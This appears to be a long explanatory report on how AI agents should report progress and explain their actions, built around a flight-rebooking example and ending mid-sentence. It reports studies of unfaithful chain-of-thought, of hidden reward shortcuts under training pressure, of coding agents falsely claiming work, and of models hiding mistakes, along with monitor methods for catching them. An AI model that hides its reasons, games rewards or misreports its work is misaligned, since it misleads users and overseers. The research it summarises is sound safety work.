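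Their experiment used data analysis, where defensible choices of method can lead to very different answers. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each answered two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For each question, they gave an estimate, saw what they were told was an AI's analysis, and then estimated again. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers picked because its result was the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For the other they saw a map of three or all nine analyses, with the choices behind each.

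The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and 1 means adopting it completely.

Seeing several analyses lowered the weight of extreme results by 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. People also spent 138 seconds longer on the map and, on a nine-point scale, rated the material 0.67 points harder and the presentation 0.41 points harder. About two-thirds still preferred the map. When the researchers asked what people would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative variable or model.

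The single analysis was deliberately extreme, so an agent's typical answer would probably mislead people less. The alternatives came from human experts, so it is unclear whether an agent can produce a good set itself. The differences between the three-option and nine-option groups were small and uncertain, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether three options are better than nine. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues still see a small sample of options as a promising compromise.

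Showing the traveller three options would be enough to reveal both choices the agent made without telling them: the 6:40 flight for $284, a flight tonight from the city's other airport for $296, and one tonight from the original airport for $340. Someone who meant $300 on top of the refund would probably take the $340 flight. The agent can look up all three without buying any. Two extra minutes of reading would be too long for someone in a queue, but three lines about flights are far simpler than three statistical analyses.

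### Deciding what goes where

A designer can show information to the user immediately, make it available with one tap or question, or keep it only in the trace. The studies support parts of the following procedure, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

1. List what the agent could report about what it is doing, why, and what comes next. Add every choice it made that the user's request left open.
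2. Ask of each item whether it could change what the user does now, and whether learning it later would cost more. If both answers are yes, show it at once.
3. Give the main reason in words that need no interpretation. "The price may have changed, so I'll check it again before I pay" is better than "checked 1 hour ago". Whether the stated reason is the true one is a separate problem.
4. If an open choice matters, show two or three alternatives beside the agent's proposal.
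5. Keep on request whatever helps the user compare or understand the options but is unlikely to change the decision.
6. Leave the remaining steps in the trace, and link each statement in the summary to the step that supports it. A user who doubts "hotel informed" can then open the email.
7. Go through the list again at each new stage. Li and colleagues recommend giving reasons and predictions during planning or when uncertainty is high, and short status messages while the agent carries out the plan. They are proposing a design approach and did not test it.

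Just before the agent pays for the flight, the result might look like this:

| At once | On request | Only in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The day and time of the flight, the full price, and that the agent has not paid | The other fares it found and the conditions of each ticket | Each page it opened and each search it ran |
| Why it passed over tonight's flights, and the option from the other airport | When it checked each price | Failed page loads that it retried successfully |
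| The risk to tonight's hotel room | The draft of the message to the hotel | The full text of its written reasoning |

An item can move between columns. A page that fails to load belongs in the trace if the next attempt works, but the traveller needs to know immediately if the airline's payment page keeps failing while seats are selling.

The notification could then read:

> "I haven't paid yet. I plan to book tomorrow's 6:40 a.m. flight, which lands at nine and costs $284 with your suitcase. Tonight's flights from your airport start at $340, but one from the city's other airport is $296. If you fly tomorrow, your hotel may give away tonight's room. I'll write to the hotel as soon as you choose."

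A poor version has plenty of activity in it and almost no information:

> "Good news! I've searched 14 sites and compared 62 fares to find the best option for your trip. Next step: booking."

The traveller can't tell from this that the flight has moved to the morning, or that the agent ignored an airport. The numbers may even do harm. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which visible signs of computation made people think more highly of a result, regardless of its quality.

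To choose between two drafts, the designer can show each to a different group of people for ten seconds, take the phone away and ask the three questions about the departure day, tonight's flights and the hotel room. If people miss the departure day, it needs to be more prominent, even if they say they liked the message. If they answer everything correctly without the line about the other airport, the message should still include that line, because the questions don't test whether anyone would have thought of that airport on their own.

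## Reporting progress by voice

The notification about the 6:40 flight is 60 words long. On a phone screen, the traveller can find the price at a glance, skip the rest and look again later. Read aloud at about 150 words a minute, it takes roughly half a minute, partly because "$284" becomes "two hundred and eighty-four dollars". The traveller has to hear it in order and may forget the first price before hearing the last.

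### What speech changes

Users can't look back at a spoken update. If a boarding announcement drowns out the agent as it gives a departure time, the traveller has to ask for the time again, and the agent may mishear the question.

Speech also competes with whatever else the listener is doing. According to earlier research summarised in *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), listening interferes with steering less than looking at or touching a screen does, which is why voice suits a car. But even a hands-free conversation shrinks the area in which drivers notice things, and drivers underestimate how much distraction affects them. The conflict is more direct when the other activity also requires listening. For example, a traveller who is talking to airline staff cannot follow the agent at the same time.

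When a voice agent is silent, users can't tell whether it is working, is waiting for an answer or has crashed, whereas a screen can keep showing "waiting for your approval". Kirmayr and colleagues call this "ambiguous silence", a term from earlier work on speech interfaces. They also cite findings that people take a delay to mean that the system has failed. Agents often need more than 10 seconds, which is about how long people's attention lasts according to a long-standing rule they cite.

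### Updates every five seconds

Kirmayr and colleagues, some of whom work at BMW, tested whether an in-car assistant should talk while it works. Forty-five people from one car company sat in a mock-up of a car and read requests aloud. The shorter task, for example finding the fastest route to work with a McDonald's on the way, took three steps and 26 seconds. The longer one took six steps and 45 seconds, and required the assistant to find a contact, get the address from an email, check the battery and plan a charging stop if needed.

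In the silent version, the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning…" and said nothing until it began its full answer after 18 or 33 seconds. In the other version, it reported a planned step or a result every five seconds, aloud and on a display, and ended with a shorter summary. Both versions took the same total time. Each person tried both versions of both tasks, once with nothing else to do and once while using mouse clicks to keep a simulated car in its lane.

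| Rating | Average change with updates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | +1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.3 | 0.01 to 0.6 |
| Experience: handling of risks (−3 to 3) | +0.7 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Experience: dependability (−3 to 3) | +0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Experience: attractiveness (−3 to 3) | +0.4 | 0.04 to 0.7 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | −4.4 | −8.5 to −0.4 |

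The largest effect was on perceived speed, although the updates saved no time. They also made a long wait more bearable. Between the short and the long task, the speed rating fell from 4.1 to 3.6 with the silent assistant, but only from 5.2 to 5.0 with the talking one. Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the updates to increase workload, but it fell slightly, mainly because frustration was lower. Mental demand did not change significantly. The updates helped whether or not people were also steering.

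The experiment didn't measure how well people stayed in their lane, so the lower workload ratings don't show that updates are safe for drivers. It also didn't test an assistant that just said "working on it". Kirmayr and colleagues argue from earlier research that updates need real content, but their data can't separate the value of the content from the relief of hearing something. The silent assistant also saved everything for one long answer, so the two versions differed in how much information people heard at once as well as in whether the assistant spoke while it worked.

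The extra trust was probably not justified. People rated the assistant as more reliable when it talked, but the researchers had scripted every response and every task succeeded, so it was just as reliable when it kept quiet. Updates could still help people judge the assistant better. A driver who hears after 15 seconds that the assistant took the address from an email can object that the email is old, whereas the silent assistant mentions the email only just before it starts navigation. To test whether drivers would object, researchers would need to put a wrong address in some of the tasks and count how many people stopped the assistant.

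### Fuller at first, shorter later

In interviews afterwards, participants wanted full reports from a new assistant and shorter ones once they trusted it. "With more trust, it can say less," one said. They wanted full reports again whenever a request was new, ambiguous or risky. Many were happy for the assistant to pick a fast-food stop by itself, but one said that with emails "a lot can go wrong". They disagreed about whether it should talk over music, and many asked for a way to mute it.

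These are predictions by people who had used the assistant for less than an hour, and nobody has yet tested them over months of use. If an agent's reports get shorter because it has handled simple return tickets well, it could then say too little about a cancelled flight. It would be safer to shorten reports separately for each kind of task, and to keep the report before a payment at full length whatever the agent's record.

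Kirmayr and colleagues limit their advice to tasks that last from several seconds to about a minute. During tasks that take many minutes, constant updates would probably overwhelm people, so the agent should work in the background. The flight search may be short enough for the advice to apply, but the wait for the hotel's reply is too long.

### When to speak unprompted

The BMW participants had just made a request and were expecting an answer, whereas *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) studied an agent that starts talking on its own. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore a virtual-reality headset and rode as passengers in a simulated driverless car. One version of the agent spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, 20 seconds later or not at all, following a plan the researchers had fixed in advance for each event and what the passenger was doing.

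| Event and passenger's activity | Selective agent | Interruption, 1 to 7 (always speaks → selective) | Usefulness, 1 to 7 (always speaks → selective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing; watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Work zone; watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle; phone task with breaks | Speaks at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
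| Later arrival time; phone task with breaks | Speaks 20 s later | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point; watching a video | Speaks 20 s later | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown; watching a video | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Delaying messages worked best. Passengers found delayed messages less interrupting and better timed than immediate ones, and about as useful. Silence interrupted even less, but people missed the information. Some had used the messages to check that the car had noticed a hazard, and one complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Average trust was the same for both versions. People who already trusted driverless cars liked the selective agent much better than people who did not.

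Both versions gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, yet their interruption ratings differed by 0.6, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table may mean little. The drops for delayed and silent messages were more than twice as large. However, the selective version handled each event in only one way, so the study cannot show whether, for example, a delayed message about the pedestrian would have done better than silence.

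The traveller can't see the agent searching, whereas a passenger can at least see the pedestrian through the windscreen, so silence leaves the traveller less informed. As a compromise, several passengers suggested a brief acknowledgement at once and the details later. Hamid and colleagues recommend treating the two as separate decisions. A message such as "The airline has answered, details when you're ready" would let a traveller finish a conversation first. But a message can wait only if it will still be useful later, so an agent should interrupt a podcast to report that the last seat under $300 is about to sell.

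### Offering information or waiting for a question

An agent could say very little and let people ask for the rest. Zang and Jeon's *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022) compared this with telling them everything at once. Drivers in a simulator sat beside a small humanoid robot that warned them of hazards and told them when to take over from the automated car. The "push" robot gave the instruction, the reason and how the system knew. The "pull" robot gave only the instruction, such as "Please take over", and drivers could say "more information" up to twice per event. Everything the robot said was accurate for 13 of the 25 drivers whose data the researchers analysed, but only 60% was accurate for the other 12.

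The drivers used fewer than 20% of their chances to ask for more, and 84% preferred the push robot. They rated it as more intelligent and competent, but found the pull robot warmer. Every driver met the push robot first because the researchers wanted them to know what they could ask for. This fixed order may have influenced both results. Drivers also have little time to ask questions when they are taking over a car.

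Drivers with the inaccurate robot reported more effort (41 against 26 out of 100) and scored lower on questions about their surroundings (0.64 against 0.81 out of 1). Yet their ratings of its accuracy and of their trust in it did not differ significantly from the accurate group's, and they obeyed its requests to take over about as often. With a dozen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in trust. Zang and Jeon suggest that people may have started with too much trust, or that the robot's explanations of its own faults may have limited the loss of trust.

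A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (2023), reports an experiment with 53 drivers and three levels of information. The second level was associated with higher trust, lower workload and better situation awareness, but only when the agent was reliable.

The low number of requests is the most useful finding for the traveller. The traveller will probably never ask "Are there any flights from the other airport?", so the agent should mention that airport without being asked.

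### Delay, interruption and tools

Speech systems can now answer very quickly, but they take longer when they use tools. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes "full-duplex" systems, which listen while they speak. One of them, Moshi, can respond in about 200 milliseconds. In a test of tool use with recorded speech and simulated services, one system took 6.9 seconds per task and completed 60% of tasks on the first attempt. A faster one took 4.3 seconds but responded to only 78% of requests. A third system converted speech to text, worked on the text and converted its answer back to speech. It always responded but took 10.1 seconds and interrupted people more often.

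Agents can also speak while their tools run. DuplexSLA, a system that produces speech and tool requests on a shared clock, chose the right tool request in 86% of 900 test cases, with a delay of 0.65 seconds. A system that worked in separate stages reached 91% after 2.8 seconds. A designer can hide some of this delay by having the agent acknowledge the user's request immediately and take longer over the search.

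Speed is riskier when the agent spends money. If the traveller says, "Book the 6:40, no, wait, the one tonight," a system that acts before the sentence ends may already have requested the 6:40. Xu and colleagues report tests in which models committed to the superseded instruction. They recommend deciding separately whether the person has finished speaking and whether the agent knows enough to act. The agent can start looking up fares before the traveller finishes speaking, since a search is easy to discard, but it should hold back the payment.

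Listeners also say "mm-hmm", which usually means "go on", and an agent that falls silent each time it hears this becomes tiring to listen to. One classifier in the survey distinguished pauses, encouragement, interruptions and continued speech with about 96% accuracy. When the traveller does interrupt, the agent must also decide what to do with the work in progress. A payment can still go through after the agent stops talking, so an agent that stops when the traveller says "wait" must then say whether it has paid.

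A voice agent can also sound confident while announcing something that has not happened. Xu and colleagues point out that sending a request to a service, having it accepted and getting the intended result are three different events. One benchmark checks the final state of a database after retail, airline and telecom tasks. The speech models tested succeeded on 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Newer models may well do better, but an agent should still say "your seat is confirmed" only after checking the booking with the airline.

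### Three ways to report the flight search

Suppose the traveller is walking through the terminal with earphones in and the phone in a pocket, and the search takes 50 seconds. The times below count from when the traveller finishes speaking. The scripts are untested illustrations.

The silent version reads out the notification written for the screen:

| Time | What the traveller hears |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | A short tone |
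| 0:50 to 1:19 | The whole notification, from "I haven't paid yet" to "I'll write to the hotel as soon as you choose" |

Everything in it is true and relevant, but it comes all at once after 49 seconds of silence. By then the traveller may have decided that the agent has failed and started booking on the airline's app. The traveller also can't correct a misunderstanding about the budget until the search is over.

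The sparse version spreads the same facts out:

| Time | What the traveller hears |
|---|---|
| 0:01 to 0:11 | "Looking for a flight tonight or early tomorrow, up to $300 in total, with a suitcase. I'll check with you before I pay." |
| 0:20 to 0:27 | "Tonight's flights from your airport start at $340, so I'm checking the other airport." |
| 0:37 and 0:47 | A soft tick, which means that the agent is still working |
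| 0:50 to 1:07 | "Two choices, and I haven't paid for either. Tonight from the other airport, $296. Or tomorrow at 6:40 in the morning from yours, $284, but your hotel may give away tonight's room. Which one?" |
| 1:30 to 1:35, if there is no answer | "I'm waiting for you to choose. Both flights are on your phone." |
| After the traveller has approved the 6:40 flight and the airline has confirmed it | "The airline has confirmed your seat for 6:40 tomorrow. I've emailed the hotel, but it hasn't answered." |

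Each spoken line gives the traveller something to correct, decide or stop worrying about. Someone who meant $300 on top of the refund can object at 0:11, or at 0:27 after hearing that the agent skipped a $340 flight. The line at 1:30 shows that the agent is waiting and has not crashed. After that, the agent should stop talking and leave a notification, because repeating the question every 20 seconds would not help someone going through security.

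The over-talkative version reports each step:

| Time | What the traveller hears |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | "Great, I'd be happy to help you with that! Let me find you a new flight." |
| 0:09 | "I'm opening the airline's website." |
| 0:14 | "The website is open. I'm searching for flights." |
| 0:19 | "I found eleven flights. I'm comparing the prices now." |
| 0:25 | "Some of tonight's flights are over budget, so I'm filtering those out." |
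| 0:32 | "One page didn't load. I'm trying it again." |
| 0:37 | "That worked! I'm checking the baggage fees." |
| 0:43 | "Nearly there. I'm ranking your options." |
| 0:50 | "Good news! The best option is tomorrow at 6:40. Shall I go ahead?" |

This agent talks about as often as the one in the BMW experiment, and users might well rate it as highly for speed. But it never tells the traveller what budget it assumed, what tonight's flights cost or that the hotel room is at risk. The one line that matters, at 0:25, sounds like all the others, and a traveller who has stopped listening by then will miss it. A traveller who agrees at 0:50 also can't tell whether the agent will pay immediately or show the price first.

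### What belongs on a screen

When there is a screen, an agent can say what is urgent and show the rest as text. Kirmayr and colleagues cite research in which a spoken cue that directed people to visual information took less effort than using one channel alone. In another study they cite, text summaries shown beside speech helped drivers remember what they had heard, while keywords took less effort to process. After the agent says "Two choices, and I haven't paid for either", the phone can show the flights side by side, including the $340 one that the spoken version leaves out of the final choice. Times, prices and ticket conditions are easier to compare in a list. A screen is also better for a booking reference or hotel address that strangers in a queue should not overhear.

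The agent's state should also stay visible, in words such as "searching", "waiting for you" or "payment failed". Colour can make the state easier to notice. In the laboratory part of *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, 18 of 24 participants preferred an assistant with ambient colour cues to one with conventional visual feedback or none. Colour alone would not tell a new or colour-blind user whether the agent was working or waiting.

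A driver can use much less of this than someone standing in a terminal. Car industry guidelines limit a single glance at an in-car display to two seconds and all the glances for one task to 20 seconds, so the display should show only a few words while the car is moving and leave the fare comparison until it has parked. The traveller may hear only half of what the agent says and take the phone out ten minutes later, so the first line on the screen should make sense to someone who heard none of it: "Not paid yet. Choose a flight."

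## Explaining actions truthfully

Suppose the traveller approves the 6:40 flight, then hears that a colleague booked on the same cancelled flight left on another one tonight. The traveller asks the agent, "What happened with my booking?" The question could be about what the agent did, why, or whether that was a good choice. The agent can answer all three in one fluent paragraph, but each answer needs different evidence.

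| Question | Evidence needed | For the flight |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | A log | The searches it ran, the payment, and the airline's booking code |
| Why did it do that? | An account of causes | What put the 6:40 flight first, and what would have put another flight first |
| Was it justified? | An argument | The fares, the risk to the hotel room, and how much each matters to the traveller |

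A log can prove that the agent paid $284, but not why it ranked the 6:40 flight first. If the agent says the price decided the ranking, someone could test that by changing the price and running the search again to see whether the ranking changes. The choice can be justified even if the agent made it for a poor reason, since an agent that picked the first flight on the page may still have picked the best one.

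### Three kinds of explanation

*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (Jang and Sundar, 2026) proposes three kinds of explanation for agents. An action-process explanation covers what the system did, in what order and why, and which part did each step. An uncertainty explanation covers what the system assumed, what information it lacks and where its result is most likely to be wrong. A coordination explanation covers how several agents divided the work and settled disagreements.

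Coordination matters because people can mistake agreement between agents for confirmation. Suppose one agent looks up fares, another picks a flight and a third checks the choice. The traveller may be reassured that all three agree on $284, but the agents may all have relied on the same out-of-date page. Jang and Sundar call this trust in agreement the consensus heuristic. They expect a similar effect when a system presents one of its agents as a specialist. A useful coordination explanation would include the fact that the checking agent never looked up the fare itself.

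Jang and Sundar want users to see the planned actions and the division of work before the agent starts, when corrections are easy. They would show uncertainties during or after the task and let users choose which explanations appear, since showing everything at once could overwhelm them. Their position paper doesn't test these proposals. Its action-process category also combines the log of the agent's actions with the reasons given for them. A traveller who finds that the payment is correct may then believe the stated reason too, although the payment record doesn't support it.

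### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, from the conversation so far and the patterns it learned in training. It doesn't look up its reasons in a stored record. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The written steps help explain the answer because it depends partly on them, but something in the prompt can still influence the answer without appearing in those steps.

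A model's explanation can leave out the real cause of its answer, even when the question is ordinary. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes models that were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes they answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The likely cause was a general leaning towards "yes" or "no", which the models did not mention in their arguments.

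Reasoning can also be readable without having much effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each written step changes a model's likely outcome. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, responses to prompts without a hint typically contained at least one step that made a lasting difference. When the prompt included a hint, most responses contained no such step, because the hint had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began.

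### Testing explanations with planted hints

Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, but they can plant one and see whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
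3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts and found that models followed them without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, both now old. When a cue had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

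Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and bigger models did not do clearly better. The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
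| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two influences that models acknowledged least are also the ones a personal agent meets most often: its own past choices and somebody's opinion.

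The higher rates since 2025 do not show that models have become more honest. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in his study. Judging the same 10,276 cases another way gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Comparing hints within one study gives better evidence than comparing rates between studies.

Users usually see only the answer, where models acknowledge hints much less often than in their reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a reason directly into a model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted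 reasons changed the output, but the models tended not to disclose them.

### Influences that arrive through tools

In these tests the hint is usually in the question, but an agent also picks up information from emails, files and web pages. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the hint makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's leanings. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool request, and were either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the leanings.

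The researchers then counted the answers that followed the preference although the reasoning never recorded a decision to do so:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records the decision in 30 of those 50, the unrecorded share of all answers is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

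For all 15 models, this share was 0.03 to 0.21 higher when the preference came through a tool. It was usually higher too when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded fewer decisions based on the user's message. Warning the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably help.

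A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could partly detect the tailoring. It read each response on its own and scored how far the response was tailored to the user. A randomly picked tailored response scored higher than a randomly picked untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing Luna the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

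The traveller's agent could easily be in this position. Suppose it finds an old email in which the traveller complained about arriving somewhere after midnight. It ranks the morning flight first for that reason but explains the ranking by price. The traveller then has no chance to object that the complaint was about one bad trip. The experiment used opinion questions and a scripted tool request, so its rates may not carry over to bookings. Its results are still a good reason to have the agent list any personal information it read while making a choice, whether or not its reasoning mentions it.

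### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

A developer might try to solve the problem by training a model to write better reasoning, which can go wrong, as Google found by accident. Models are rewarded for good results during training, and they can learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage.

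| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of any released model, and a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it remained useful for catching them.

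*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to a product that shows reasoning to its users. Users will probably prefer tidy reasoning to reasoning that includes "I couldn't load the baggage fees, so I'll guess". If the company trains the model on their ratings, it may teach the model to hide the guess instead of checking the fee.

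The company can avoid this by keeping the model's reasoning separate from the explanation users read. It can train the model to write short, clear explanations, and check them against the log, without rewarding it for reasoning that reads well. Users can still open the reasoning, but a product shouldn't present it as proof of how the agent decided.

### Reports of work that did not happen

An agent can also be wrong about what it did, but this problem is simpler because the log can reveal the mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI disclosed cases in which its models hid mistakes and made up data.

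In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading coding agents to review collections of files, then compared each final report with the log. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it did not tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. In the runs with these false claims, agents missed almost twice as many of the defects the researchers had planted as in the runs that covered every file. Splitting the work among several agents got more files read but did not make the reports more honest.

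A report can also mislead without inventing anything. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, describes a website feature, built with a coding agent, that notified search engines about changed pages. The feature reported how many pages it had submitted, but it was counting attempts, and the search service was rejecting every one. This is a single developer's anecdote, but the same mistake would matter to the traveller. The agent should check what happened to its message to the hotel before it reports success, just as it should with the seat on the plane.

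Users who are given the log won't necessarily find the error. For *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people who use language models daily watched screen recordings of three web tasks that an agent had failed, and took about 15 minutes to find what had gone wrong. Typical errors were small, such as choosing "round trip" when the user had asked for a one-way flight. The paper's system checks the state of the page before and after important steps, so people can verify a few key states without replaying every click. When booking a flight, the details worth checking before paying are the date, the airports, the number of passengers and the total price.

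### Searching the record for undisclosed decisions

A list of states to check works when the designer knows what could go wrong, but in longer tasks the agent may make an important decision that nobody thought to list. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such decisions and attaching evidence to them. A second model, called the monitor, reads a reorganised version of the record and picks out decisions that the user should verify, rather than checking the agent's report sentence by sentence.

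For a log of an agent's work, the method goes as follows:

1. Software divides the log into pieces of evidence. Each piece is either a paragraph from one of the agent's messages or a tool request with its result, and each keeps an identifier and its original position.
2. The software groups the pieces into behaviours. A behaviour links what the user demanded, what the agent did and how it responded.
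3. It groups related behaviours by task and records explicit connections between the groups.
4. It presents the current task separately from earlier ones, with the behaviours in their original order.
5. The monitor compares this material with the user's requirements. It lists the decisions that need checking and cites the identifiers of the supporting evidence.

For the hotel message, one behaviour would group the traveller's request, the email the agent sent, and the agent's report of "hotel informed". If the mail service returned an error, that error would appear beside the email. The first four steps follow fixed rules and use no language model, so they can group the evidence badly but can't make it up. The monitor can still misinterpret the evidence.

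Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on software projects, using three tests of 100 cases each. The first test removed requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor had to find where the code had made decisions that the instructions no longer specified. The second changed the code's behaviour in ways the project's existing tests did not catch. The third used real conversations between people and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor had to identify the decision that led to the objection.

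The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the eight models. In each pair, the first score is for a monitor that read the original material, and the second is for one that used the new method.

| Test | Identifying the decision | Finding the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | 0.35 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| Changed behaviour | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.56 |
| Real objections | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.56 |

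In the changed-behaviour test, the new method made the monitors much better at finding the altered code but only slightly better at explaining what the change meant. The evidence score for real objections is the share of cases in which the monitor cited at least one right piece of evidence. Even with the new method, the average monitor cited none in more than four cases out of ten.

Longer logs made the task harder. For three of the monitors reading the original logs, the share of cases with at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of logs to 42% in the longest third. The new method raised the figure for the longest logs by 11 percentage points.

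Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, all the checks on a connection to an outside service had passed, but only because the software had reused a saved response. The review found no live request in the record, so Codex told the user that the connection was still unverified. In another, an apparent improvement came from training a model on data meant for testing it. Without the review, Codex had not disclosed the main problem in any of the five tasks. The five tasks are illustrations and don't establish a success rate. The experiments tested models rather than people, so it isn't yet known whether people make better decisions when they see the monitor's findings.

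### Can an unfaithful explanation still be useful?

Some researchers think that faithfulness gets too much attention. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) cites research in which accurate explanations of a model still failed to help people make decisions. In one of the paper's scenarios, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app what she said that raised concern. The app replies with fatigue counts, blood-pressure averages and a medication score. The answer is accurate, but it confuses her, and she never mentions the problem to her doctor.

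An unfaithful reason can still contain useful facts. If an agent recommends a morning flight and says "Tonight's flights from your airport start at $340", the traveller can check that price and decide, whatever led the agent to recommend the morning. Young describes a related argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

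The objection is that people can't tell which reasons to discount. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, a man asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it gave priority to family-friendly parks because he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. He had told it both things, so the explanation is convincing, but he can't know whether they affected the recommendation or the assistant added them afterwards. Mathur and Desai warn that such a fluent, personal explanation may lead him to trust the assistant too much. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which imperfect or incorrect explanations made people rely too heavily on AI.

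The disagreement is partly about what the explanation is for. The traveller mainly needs true facts about the options to accept or refuse one flight, but needs to know the real cause of the recommendation to correct the agent or predict what it will do next time. A traveller who thinks price decided the ranking might raise the budget to $400 for the next trip. If the agent was actually acting on the old email about late arrivals, it will recommend another dawn flight.

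### Giving reasons that someone can check

Designers can make some reasons checkable by using code, rather than the model's free-form reasoning, to make the decision. Young describes an approach by Qing Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a problem into code, which then produces the answer. An agent could handle the budget the same way. If a short program removes every fare above $300 and sorts the rest by price, the log will show exactly why a flight came first. This doesn't work for open-ended judgements, such as whether the traveller would mind changing airports. For those, the developer can rerun the search with one fact changed and see whether the recommendation changes.

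When the traveller asks why the agent recommended the morning flight, an agent that used such a program could answer:

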